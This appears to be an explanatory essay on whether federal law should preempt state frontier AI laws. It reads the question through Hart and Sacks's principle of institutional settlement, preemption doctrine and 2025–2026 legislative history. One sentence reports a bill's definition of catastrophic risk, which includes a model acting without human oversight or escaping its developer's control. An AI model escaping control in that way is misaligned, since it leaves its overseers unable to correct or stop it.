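# Hart and Sacks's principle of institutional settlement and the federal preemption of state AI laws

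## Who makes rules for frontier AI in the United States

The principle of institutional settlement is an idea from American legal theory. It holds that a decision duly reached by a duly established procedure binds the whole society until someone duly changes it. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two professors at Harvard Law School, set it out in *The Legal Process*, teaching materials that they circulated in 1958. Later legal writers joined to it the idea that each question should go to the institution best suited to decide it. Both ideas bear on a dispute that neither man could have foreseen: whether federal law should displace the laws that American states have passed on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. (Albert Sacks has no part in that dispute. David Sacks, whom National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) describes as a White House adviser, and who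 predicted in the spring of 2026 that Congress could pass AI legislation within months, is a different person.)

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Congress has considered several bills but had passed none as of early December 2026. A company that trains a frontier model is therefore subject to as many as three state regimes, general law such as fraud and negligence, and any commitments it has made to the White House.

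### What counts as a frontier model

Legislators use the amount of computing that goes into training as a stand-in for a model's capability, which is hard to measure and can't be measured before the model exists. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). California's law uses the same figure. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a high-end AI chip in the mid-2020s, would need more than three thousand years to reach this threshold, so only companies that can run many thousands of such chips at once come near it.

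The bill then sorts developers into three tiers, with duties that increase at each tier. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer also has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. A very large frontier developer has gross revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

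The bill's sponsors are concerned with "catastrophic risk," a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helped someone develop or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

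Small differences in such definitions change whom a law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with an earlier House draft from June 2026 and found that even the draft's lowest tier covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The state laws have a revenue test only for large developers. If a laboratory with less revenue had managed to train a frontier model, only the state laws would have covered it, and if the draft had displaced them, no frontier law would have. The computing threshold would also miss a dangerous model that took less computing to train. The July bill would let a federal official raise that threshold by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it.

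Frontier laws are a small part of what states have done about AI. Colorado's 2024 act dealt with algorithmic discrimination, and Portland, Oregon, restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. These rules mostly concern people who deploy a system in a particular place. Frontier laws apply to developers, who typically train a model once and offer it everywhere, so a California testing rule can affect the product that people use in Texas.

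The White House wants to keep states out of AI regulation because it considers AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications", as National Law Review reports. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that states test legal responses to new problems, and that a federal bar would stop them from acting when rules are most needed.

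### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution provides for collisions between federal and state law. Its Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them whatever state law provides. Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law under that clause. The word "valid" carries weight here. Congress may legislate only under the powers that the Constitution gives it, which for AI means chiefly the power over interstate commerce, and a federal agency may preempt only with authority that it has from Congress. Where no valid federal law touches a subject, state law normally stands. (Courts do strike down some state laws for discriminating against interstate commerce, or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has kept silent. Lawyers treat that as a separate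 doctrine.)

Preemption comes in three kinds: express, field and conflict.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly bars state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Act barred state attorneys general from using state consumer laws to police airfare advertisements.

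Even without explicit statutory language, courts infer field preemption where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Nuclear safety is a standard example. Whether a state law falls within an occupied field can depend on why the state passed it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, but it let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because it accepted that the state had acted for economic reasons and not out of concern about radiation.

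Conflict preemption displaces a state law when nobody could obey both it and a particular federal law, or when the state law would defeat the federal law's purpose. The Supreme Court applied the second ground in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal regulators had let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint so that airbags would be introduced gradually, and the Court held that an injured driver could not use local tort law to sue Honda for leaving the airbag out.

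Most of the AI proposals in Congress have relied on express preemption, which leaves courts the least to infer, though it can still leave them a good deal. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House draft of June 2026 did not name the state laws it would displace. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says only that the wording "could preempt several state laws", including the three frontier laws. The sponsors' intentions are clearer for the July bill, because Trahan's summary names the three statutes as its targets. The Federal Trade Commission also put forward a theory of conflict preemption in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. Under that theory, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" so far as it conflicts with a federal scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency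 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

Anyone drafting a preemption clause must also decide how much state law it displaces. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling bars stricter state rules on the same matter. Federal law on medical devices is a ceiling because states may not impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

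A federal ceiling can preempt state laws without putting much of a federal rule in their place. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged that it would have preempted every state law aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Some later proposals pair preemption with federal duties, and the question for those is whether the duties are worth the loss of the state laws.

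Trahan describes the revised FRONTIER Act as "floor preemption," meaning that more protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would give way. Broadband Breakfast raises the difficulty of deciding which law is more protective. Suppose that federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, and that a state allows only 24 hours but counts fewer events as incidents. Someone would have to decide whether the state law is more protective than the federal one.

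A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had one, covering generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchasing and use of AI. A state law that appears to fall within a savings clause can still be preempted. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause that preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court held that the driver's suit was preempted because ordinary conflict preemption still applied.

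### The dispute so far

The dispute over who makes the rules for frontier AI has led to an executive order, several drafts and three state statutes in about a year and a half.

- **1 July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, as Hung recounts.
- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signed SB 53, a law on transparency for frontier developers.
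- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **Later in December 2025:** New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, that state's frontier law.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **May 2026:** The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which has since become law.
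- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- **23 July 2026:** The same two members and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, presenting it as a uniform national standard in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
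- **14 September 2026:** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state AI laws.
- **30 September 2026:** Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on audits and internal controls.
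- **19 November 2026:** Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws stand.
- **19 November 2026:** Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which one of them called "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- **4 December 2026:** Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier bills (the revised FRONTIER Act, a full draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act) and noted that none of them preempts stronger state laws.
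- **6 December 2026:** The companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Hashim and colleagues call the turn away from ceilings "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", but it may not last. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump keeps the veto, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version of the bill he once led. The technology trade group CCIA also still wants a single national rulebook, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

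### The question

Congress could probably settle the dispute over state frontier AI laws if it had the votes. Developers train and sell frontier models across state lines, so Congress can regulate them under its commerce power. Hung doubts that this power would allow a blanket bar like the 2025 moratorium, but none of the three bills of December 2026 contains one.

The law of preemption does not answer the harder question of whether Congress *should* displace the state laws. One reason to do so, given in the White House framework, is that state laws should not govern areas "better suited to the Federal Government". This is an allocation claim, that a question should go to the institution best suited to decide it. Hart and Sacks's principle supports a different claim, the acceptance claim, that others must respect a duly made decision even if they would have decided otherwise.

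The two claims can conflict. Even if federal institutions are better suited to regulate frontier developers, Congress has not made a decision about them, and three state legislatures have, through their ordinary procedures. No published work appears to have used Hart and Sacks to argue for or against AI preemption, so anyone who wants such an argument has to build it from their materials. Does their theory of who should decide give a reason for federal law to displace state law here, or a reason to leave the states alone until Congress acts?

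## What Hart and Sacks meant by institutional settlement

Hart and Sacks gave the principle of institutional settlement only a few pages near the start of *The Legal Process*, which is almost 1,400 pages long in its published edition. Most of the book consists of court decisions, commentary and fifty-five problems in which the student has to draft a lease, advise a legislator or, most often, decide a case. Readers have to piece the theory together from the notes in between, and their versions of it differ considerably.

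### The authors and their unfinished book

Henry Hart joined the Harvard law faculty in 1934 and began teaching its course on legislation in 1938. According to Eskridge and Frickey's *The Making of The Legal Process* (1994), most American legal scholars at the time had come to see law as a means of carrying out social policy. This view was uncomfortable because Nazi law carried out policy too, and the scholars wanted to explain why American law deserved more respect. Some pointed to its basis in reasoned principle, others to its democratic origins. In 1940 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller combined the two answers by arguing that democratic government kept American laws reasonable.

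Hart left Harvard in 1942 for the Office of Price Administration, the federal agency that controlled prices during the war. The agency wrote general economic plans while dealing with particular problems across the country, and Hart came back with new enthusiasm for teaching how legislatures, agencies and courts work together. Albert Sacks took his course in 1948. According to a classmate, Hart opened it by asking "What is our idea of 'law,' Mr. Sacks", and addressed him as president of the law review.

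Hart and Sacks produced four versions of their joint materials between 1955 and 1958 (Sebok 1996, *Reading The Legal Process*). They signed a contract with Foundation Press in 1956 but never delivered a manuscript, probably because of ill health, Hart's perfectionism and, after Hart's death in 1969, Sacks's duties as dean. Lawyers passed around photocopies of the 1958 "tentative edition" until Foundation Press published it in 1994, edited by Eskridge and Frickey. The book was famous long before that. Harvard taught the course for thirty years, and five of the Supreme Court justices serving in the mid-1990s had studied the materials there.

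From here on, "Hart" alone means Henry Hart (1904–1969), not H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992), the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Law*. The two are easy to confuse, partly because H. L. A. Hart visited Harvard in the 1950s and wrote an essay there, which the *Harvard Law Review* published decades later with an introduction by Nicola Lacey. Legal History Blog's *Barzun on the Two Harts* (2020) introduces an essay on the pair by Charles Barzun, a law professor at the University of Virginia.

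### From interdependence to a duty to accept

Hart and Sacks derive their principle from the fact that people depend on one another. Their reasoning is easier to follow with a case that Hart taught before and after the war, *Norway Plains Co. v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1854). A railroad had carried a company's goods to their destination and put them in its depot, where a fire destroyed them before anyone collected them. The company wanted the railroad to pay for the goods.

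Manufacturers and railroads depend on each other, and neither can plan without some shared understanding of who bears the loss when goods are damaged. Hart and Sacks call understandings of this kind substantive arrangements. They include rules about what people must do, must not do and may do. Under the substantive rule of the 1850s, a carrier had to pay for almost any loss in transit, even if it had taken every care.

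Rules like this are indeterminate, meaning they leave some cases open. The carrier rule didn't make clear whether goods sitting in a depot at the end of the line were still in transit. Some rules leave more open than others. Wellman explains in *Dworkin and the Legal Process Tradition* that Hart and Sacks used the word "rule" only for a legal direction that people can apply just by finding out what happened, such as a speed limit. They contrasted rules with standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which also require people to evaluate what happened. Conditions also change, so a rule that suited wagons might not suit railroads.

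A society therefore needs a second set of arrangements, the constitutive ones, for clarifying, applying and changing its substantive rules. They include courts, legislatures and agencies, and private procedures such as making contracts. In *Norway Plains* the arrangement was a court, where Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that the railroad's strict liability as a carrier ended once it had unloaded the goods into its warehouse, and that afterwards it had to pay only if it had been careless. Later, legislatures and then regulators took up the liability of carriers, and Hart's teaching materials followed the rule from one institution to the next. Hart and Sacks thought constitutive arrangements more fundamental than substantive ones, because they produce a society's substantive rules and those rules can't work without them.

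The last step is the duty to accept what these procedures produce. If the company could treat Shaw's decision as one more opinion about who should pay, the dispute would be as unsettled as it was before the court heard it. Hart and Sacks conclude that everyone in the society ought to treat a decision as binding if it is the "duly arrived at result of duly established procedures". They saw the alternative as a "disintegrating resort to violence".

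Sebok thinks that phrase echoes Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who defended political authority as the way out of a war of all against all. Hart's class notes are even closer to Hobbes, with the line "the alternative to war is peace; the alternative to force is law." Sebok also complains that Hart and Sacks argue only briefly for the principle and then treat it as obviously true.

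This complaint is fair, because the last step of the argument is weaker than the others. The argument shows that a society needs most people to accept most of its official decisions, but not that everyone has a duty to accept each one. If the company had quietly avoided paying its court costs, Massachusetts would not have slid into violence. To get a duty that applies in each case, a defender of the principle needs another premise. Fairness could supply one, since a person who relies on everyone else to accept decisions they dislike has no good claim to an exemption. Hart and Sacks leave this premise unstated.

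### What "duly" adds

Hart and Sacks's one-sentence statement of the principle uses "duly" three times, and each use places a different limit on the duty to accept decisions as binding.

A decision is *duly arrived at* when the institution that made it followed its own procedure. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House of Representatives had voted to overrule the executive branch's decision to let a foreign student stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that the vote had no legal effect, because the Constitution requires both houses to pass a measure and present it to the president before it can change anyone's legal rights. The House had a clear majority for its decision but had skipped two of the required steps.

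A procedure is *duly established* when the society's more basic arrangements give it the power to decide. An impressive institution can lack that power. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, relied on a judgment of the International Court of Justice, which had ruled in 2004 on the treaty rights of Medellín and fifty other Mexican prisoners in the United States. Young (2008), in *Supranational Rulings as Judgments and Precedents*, describes what happened next. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the judgment did not bind American courts, because Congress had not passed legislation to give it that effect. President George W. Bush had ordered state courts to comply with the judgment, and the Court held that the president could not fill the gap alone. (Young, a law professor at Duke, had helped to write a brief on Texas's side about the president's order.)

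The duty lasts *unless and until* someone duly changes the decision. Until then, people must obey the decision but may criticize it and seek its repeal. A brewer in 1925 had to obey the national ban on alcohol but was free to call it foolish, give money to its opponents and vote for candidates who promised to repeal it. The ban ended in 1933, when the states ratified another constitutional amendment. A company that lobbies Congress to displace a state AI law is likewise using an established procedure to seek change, and the principle gives no reason to object to that.

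The principle also covers decisions that aren't law. Hart and Sacks reserve the word "law" for decisions that are "general, directive, and authoritative". If a homeowner rents out a house, or a governor gives a job to an ally, the decision is directive because it directs what is to happen from then on, and authoritative because the people who made it claim that others must respect it. It isn't law because it isn't general, but others should still respect it because it was made under a broader arrangement, such as contract law or a statute on public appointments.

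### Who should decide and who must accept

The principle, as Hart and Sacks worded it, contains the acceptance claim but not the allocation claim about which institution ought to decide a question. The allocation claim has a separate history.

Eskridge and Frickey trace the allocation claim to the early twentieth century, when Justices Holmes and Brandeis argued that legislatures, more than courts, should make social policy. Felix Frankfurter, who taught Hart at Harvard and later joined the Supreme Court, broadened this into the idea of institutional competence. On this view, each organ of government has its own expertise, and good government depends on assigning each question to the right organ as well as on finding the best policy. Supporters of the New Deal used the idea to defend the new federal agencies.

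Hart and Sacks adopted the idea and pictured the legal system as a "Great Pyramid of Legal Order", with private arrangements, courts, legislatures and agencies each handling the problems suited to it. They often asked students which technique fitted a given problem, and their predecessors had used *Norway Plains* in the same way. Walter Gellhorn, one of Hart's co-authors on the pre-war materials, thought the case showed how poorly courts were equipped to learn the social and economic facts behind a policy. A legislature could hold investigations, appoint a commission or delegate the problem to an agency, and it had more sanctions to choose from.

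Both ideas are in *The Legal Process*, but only the acceptance claim is in the sentence that defines the principle. The formula that combines them appears to come from Young's 2005 article, *Institutional Settlement in a Globalizing Judicial System*. In this version, the law should assign each question to the best-suited institution, and others in the system must respect that institution's answer.

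A claim about who should decide is different from a claim that a decision already made must be accepted. Suppose that a town charter gives the council the power to decide where a new bridge goes, and the council picks a worse site than the county engineer would have chosen. The townspeople have a good argument for amending the charter so that the engineer decides next time, which is an allocation claim. But they have no argument for ignoring the vote, and a builder who put the bridge where the engineer wanted it would be acting without authority. If the council had never voted, the engineer would still be the best person to decide, but there would be no decision yet for anyone to accept.

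Courts also separate the claims in practice. In the 1960s an American company, Parsons & Whittemore Overseas, agreed to build a paperboard mill in Alexandria for RAKTA, an Egyptian company. Egypt expelled most Americans during the 1967 war with Israel, and the American company abandoned the work. An arbitration tribunal found for RAKTA. As Young recounts, an American appeals court enforced the award and said that it would refuse only if enforcement would violate the country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". It didn't ask whether it would have decided the case the same way, or whether some other body would have judged it better. The treaty on foreign arbitration awards does let courts check some points of procedure to see whether an award was duly arrived at, such as whether the losing side had proper notice and whether the arbitrators stuck to the dispute that the parties gave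 them.

In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), by contrast, the Supreme Court gave the International Court of Justice's reading of a treaty "respectful consideration" and then adopted a different one. The treaty gives arrested foreigners the right to contact their consulate. There is a decent allocation argument for letting one international court interpret a treaty for every country that signed it, but Young defends the Supreme Court's decision. Enforcing an award between two companies settles only their dispute, but accepting another court's reading of the law affects people who were never before that court and takes power away from institutions that answer to American voters.

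Young's combined formula can wrongly suggest that people owe respect only to the institution best suited to decide. Someone who thinks states are badly suited to regulate frontier AI could then argue that their frontier AI laws deserve less respect. Hart and Sacks's own wording doesn't support that argument. On their account, people owe respect to any decision duly reached through a duly established procedure, so laws made by a legislature with modest expertise can be as binding as those made by an expert one.

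### Obedience, expertise and subsidiarity

The duty of acceptance that Hart and Sacks describe differs from plain obedience in two ways. First, it depends on the procedure and lapses if officials did not follow it, whereas a person can obey out of fear or habit without caring who gave the order or how. Second, it applies to the officials themselves. A governor who signs a bill is bound by it afterwards like everyone else, and so is a legislator who voted against it.

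The principle of institutional settlement also differs from deference to experts. A patient follows a doctor's advice because the doctor is likely to be right, and has no reason to follow it if the doctor was reading someone else's chart. But a taxpayer who can prove that the assessor misread the size of a garden must still pay the assessment or appeal it. Expertise matters to the allocation claim, where it is a reason to give an institution power in the first place.

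Subsidiarity is the idea that decisions should be made at the most local level that can handle them. It is a rule about allocation, with a built-in preference for the smaller unit. Krisch (2020) applies it to disputes between foreign investors and governments, and argues that investors should normally go through domestic courts first, so that an international tribunal has a considered local decision to examine or defer to. Hart and Sacks's principle has no such preference. A duly enacted federal statute binds people as much as a duly enacted town ordinance does, and where the two conflict, American law has its own rules about which prevails. (Hart also wrote about federalism directly, and those writings bear more closely on the states.)

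### Settling a matter and serving its purpose

Hart and Sacks's principle of institutional settlement requires judges to accept what the legislature has decided. Their theory of interpretation also asks judges to read a statute in light of its purpose, and to assume that its makers were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". These two demands can conflict, as Barzun has pointed out, because the legislature's decision seems to settle less when judges reason more freely from purpose.

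*Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892) shows the problem. In 1885 Congress made it illegal to bring foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church then hired an English clergyman. The Supreme Court accepted that the words covered the contract but held that the statute did not, because Congress had been trying to stop employers from importing cheap manual workers. The Court respected Congress's settlement if Congress had settled on a policy about manual labor, but not if it had settled on the words themselves.

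Hart and Sacks tried to keep both commitments by adding limits. A court should work out a statute's purpose and give the words the meaning that best serves it, but not a meaning they cannot bear. This helps in easy cases, but in harder ones the judge has to work out the purpose before applying it, and a judge who assumes that legislators were reasonable will tend to find purposes that the judge considers reasonable. Sebok observes that the whole approach depended on being able to identify a legislature's purposes without evaluating them.

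The same tension runs through a dispute over whether Hart and Sacks were legal positivists. A positivist holds that whether a rule is law depends on who made it and how, not on whether it is good. The principle of institutional settlement sounds positivist, since it makes a bad decision as binding as a good one if both were duly made. But Hart and Sacks also say that people *ought* to accept such decisions. In their view, a lawyer who reports what the law "is" makes a special kind of "ought" statement, namely that others ought to accept a certain decision because of how it came about.

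Sebok notes that Hart and Sacks's definition of law leaves out the sovereign, whose commands were the whole of law for the nineteenth-century positivist John Austin. Wellman, writing in 1987, compares them with Ronald Dworkin, the best-known modern critic of positivism, who argued that law includes principles as well as rules and that judges can use these principles to evaluate and sometimes change existing doctrine. Wellman finds much the same view in *The Legal Process*, along with the distinction that Dworkin first drew between principles and policies. Scholars usually take Hart and Sacks to be describing law from the inside, as people who accept it see it. Barzun argues that this framing comes from H. L. A. Hart, who made the contrast between internal and external points of view famous, and that it fits *The Legal Process* badly.

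Whether the positivist or the Dworkinian reading is right matters for any law that someone thinks unwise. On the positivist reading, a state legislature's poor judgment has no bearing on whether people must accept its statute. On the Dworkinian reading, a court may interpret the statute in light of deeper principles, and the statute's merits can affect what it requires. Neither reading lets the people a statute regulates decide for themselves that it isn't binding. Hart and Sacks put settlement first in their book and call it the central idea of law, which is a good reason to lean towards accepting the statute when the two readings diverge.

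### The objection from hidden values

Institutional competence appealed to lawyers partly because it seemed to let them avoid arguments about morality and politics. They could disagree about what the law on carriers should be and still agree that a legislature was better equipped than a court to write it. In *Neutral Principles in the 1950's* (1988), Gary Peller said this view rested on a belief in a "natural, functional correlation" between kinds of disputes and kinds of institutions. He thought the belief was false and that the supposedly neutral line between process and substance was itself political. Duncan Kennedy, a Harvard law professor and a founder of the critical legal studies movement, had attacked Hart and Sacks's school in the 1970s.

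*Norway Plains* shows what they had in mind. Gellhorn ranked legislatures above courts because they can gather more information and have more tools. Someone who cared most about giving each shipper a fair hearing would have put courts first, and someone who cared most about steady, informed supervision of railroads would have preferred a commission. All three could agree on what courts, legislatures and commissions do well and still disagree about which is "best suited", because they want different things from the decision. Guido Calabresi, of Yale, raised a similar worry that talk of competence can hide a choice of values, though Wellman lists him among the theorists who acknowledged a profound debt to Hart and Sacks.

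Public choice theorists, who criticized Hart and Sacks from the right, use the tools of economics to study politics and see many statutes as bargains among interest groups. If they are right, legislators often don't act as reasonably as Hart and Sacks presumed, and a ranking of institutions that relies on that presumption will favor legislatures too much.

In *The Forgotten Foundations of Hart and Sacks* (2013), Barzun replied to the charge of hidden values by arguing that Hart and Sacks had an explicit moral theory and built their views about institutions on it. Eskridge and Frickey found course notes in Hart's papers that support this. In 1947 Hart described law as a set of processes for "promoting ends accepted as valid in the society". He told students the aim was to make "a larger pie in which all the slices will be bigger", and pressed them to ask whether a law's objective was socially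 acceptable and worth what achieving it would require. These are contestable views about what government is for, and Hart stated them openly.

Barzun's reply clears Hart and Sacks of concealment, but much of the objection remains. If an institution is well suited only in relation to some aim, then people who reject the aim have no reason to accept the ranking. A voter who cares more about how Hart's pie is divided than about how large it grows could reasonably prefer a different institution. On frontier AI, someone who mainly wants to speed up development and someone who mainly wants to prevent accidents may well disagree about which government is more competent, even if they agree about how both governments behave.

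The objection is weaker against the acceptance claim, which doesn't rank institutions. People with opposed values can each have reason to respect the same procedure, because each would rather live with some defeats than fight over everything. Procedures do favor some interests over others, and a Senate that gives every state two votes is no more neutral than a ranking of institutions. But a person who thinks the Senate is unfair can still see a reason to obey its statutes while working to change it.

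### The value of having a question settled

Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer later defended settlement without relying on Hart and Sacks's wider theory of society. *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997) argues that legislators, presidents and state officials must follow the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution even when they think it is wrong. The Court had taken this position in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), after officials in Arkansas resisted court-ordered school desegregation, but many scholars thought it had claimed too much.

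Their argument starts from the fact that people disagree about what should be done. A central function of law is to settle such questions so that people can coordinate and plan. A written constitution can do this only if people agree about what it requires, and they don't. If every official followed their own reading, the disagreements the Constitution was supposed to settle would return as disagreements about its meaning. Some institution therefore has to make the final decision. Others have to follow its rulings even when they are confident that it has made a mistake, because an official who follows only the rulings that seem correct isn't treating them as authoritative.

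This is a strong form of the acceptance claim, and it goes further than Abraham Lincoln did. Lincoln accepted that the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens, settled the case between the parties, but he denied that it settled the question for Congress and the country. On Alexander and Schauer's view, Lincoln's distinction loses most of the benefit of having a final interpreter, because every question would stay open for everyone who wasn't a party to the case.

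Alexander and Schauer also need a claim about which institution should have final authority. The value of settlement is a reason to have some final interpreter, but it doesn't show that the interpreter should be the Supreme Court. They favor the Court partly because it is insulated from elections and follows its own precedents, and so should reverse itself less often than Congress would. This is an argument about the Court's competence at keeping questions settled.

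Neal Devins and Louis Fisher disputed this in *Judicial Exclusivity and Political Instability* (1998). They argued that the Court often fails to settle divisive questions by itself, and that constitutional decisions last when the elected branches help shape them. The history of child labor laws fits their argument well. In 1918 the Court struck down a federal ban on the interstate shipment of goods made with child labor. Congress then taxed companies that employed children, and the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress passed another law in 1938, and in 1941 the Court upheld it and overruled the 1918 decision. If Congress had treated the 1918 ruling as final, the Court would have had no new statute to consider.

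Alexander and Schauer could answer that the Constitution already provides a way to change such a ruling, by amendment. Congress proposed a child labor amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Hart and Sacks's phrase "duly changed" is consistent with either view. Passing a statute that conflicts with a ruling, in the hope that the Court will reconsider, could count as a proper way to seek change or as a refusal to accept the decision.

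## How the principle applies to states and the federal government

Hart and Sacks wrote mostly about the institutions of a single government. Americans live under two, and Hart addressed that complication without Sacks in his 1954 *Columbia Law Review* article, "The Relations Between State and Federal Law".

Wells's *Who's Afraid of Henry Hart?* (1997) explains how the principle of institutional settlement leads to federalism. If a society needs its questions settled, it matters a great deal who settles which ones. The Constitution divides the power to settle them between the nation and the states, and then divides the national share among Congress, the president and the courts. Hart and Sacks wanted this power divided well, so that the principle would operate "not merely as a principle of necessity but as a principle of justice". Because somebody has to decide, necessity is enough to make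 people accept a decision even from a poorly chosen institution. The allocation claim comes from the concern for justice, which is a reason to choose the institution well.

### State law as the background

Hart described federal law as a set of additions to bodies of state law that Congress assumes to exist. Lawyers call this the interstitial view, because federal law sits in the gaps. In *De Sylva v. Ballentine* (1956), for example, the Copyright Act gave certain rights in a dead songwriter's work to the writer's "children" but didn't define the word. The Supreme Court looked to California law to decide whether a son born outside marriage counted. Part of the Copyright Act therefore depended on California family law to make sense, while California's inheritance law didn't depend on the Act.

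On this view, state law already governs AI. A developer whose model injures someone is subject to state negligence law, and its dealings with customers are subject to state contract law, whether or not Congress passes anything. A federal frontier law would change parts of that body of law and leave the rest in force. People who want to displace state law therefore have to give a reason, because state law ordinarily applies. In Hart's view, the 2025 moratorium would have been an odd federal law, since it would have removed state rules and added almost nothing in their place.

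Hart's article also contains a passage, reproduced in *Quasi-Preemption* (Hazard 2010), that supporters of preemption could quote. Hart wrote that American law is a single system with "only one ultimately authoritative voice" on any particular question. He warned that people who kept getting inconsistent directions from two governments, with no way to resolve them, would end up like Pavlov's dogs, and society would have "a nervous breakdown".

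Hart was writing about conflicting answers to the same question, so his argument doesn't call for a single set of national rules. A driver needs to know which speed limit applies on a particular road, but that doesn't mean Nevada and Vermont need the same limit. Suppose one state gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident and another gives it 72 hours. The developer can obey both laws by reporting to both states within 72 hours. If a state law did conflict with a valid federal law, the federal law would already prevail under the Supremacy Clause.

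Wells finds that the principle requires uniformity, but only in federal law. Once a federal rule exists, courts should read it the same way everywhere, since it can hardly achieve its aims if it means one thing in Ohio and another in Utah. This need for consistent interpretation is not a reason to create a federal rule.

Hart's system doesn't keep the two levels in separate compartments either. *The Relations between the Courts and the Law*, an essay that applies Hart's method to new questions, describes "a single body of substantive law" that institutions at both levels administer. State judges apply federal statutes every day, and federal judges often decide cases under state law. Wells adds that courts at each level should normally respect what courts at the other have fairly decided, even when the case raised a federal constitutional issue. So the duty to accept decisions runs in both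 directions, although federal law wins a direct conflict. (States are also governments in their own right, with their own electorates, and this puts some strain on the picture of a single system.)

### The states' voice in Congress

If state law is the normal background, something has to keep Congress from displacing too much of it. Herbert Wechsler, a Columbia law professor who had written a casebook on the federal courts with Hart, argued in "The Political Safeguards of Federalism" that Congress would mostly restrain itself. The paper appeared in the same volume of the *Columbia Law Review* as Hart's article.

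Wechsler pointed to the ways states take part in national politics. Every state has two senators, whatever its population. States controlled voters' qualifications and drew congressional districts, and presidents win office through an Electoral College that counts votes state by state. Wechsler thought the Senate in particular "cannot fail to function as the guardian of state interests as such" (quoted in Baker 2001, *Putting the Safeguards Back into the Political Safeguards of Federalism*). He concluded that the Supreme Court is on its weakest ground when it overrules Congress to protect the states, because the states' representatives have already agreed to the law.

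The Court adopted this reasoning in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), when it held that Congress could make a city's transit system pay the federal minimum wage and overtime. It admitted that the states had lost some influence since 1789. State legislatures, for instance, chose senators until the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters in 1913. Critics of *Garcia* replied that the safeguards had already weakened badly by then, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Flashback Friday*.

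Under the principle of institutional settlement, Wechsler's argument makes a federal statute easier for states to accept. If the states had a real voice in the procedure that produced it, they are in the position of a legislator who voted against a bill and lost.

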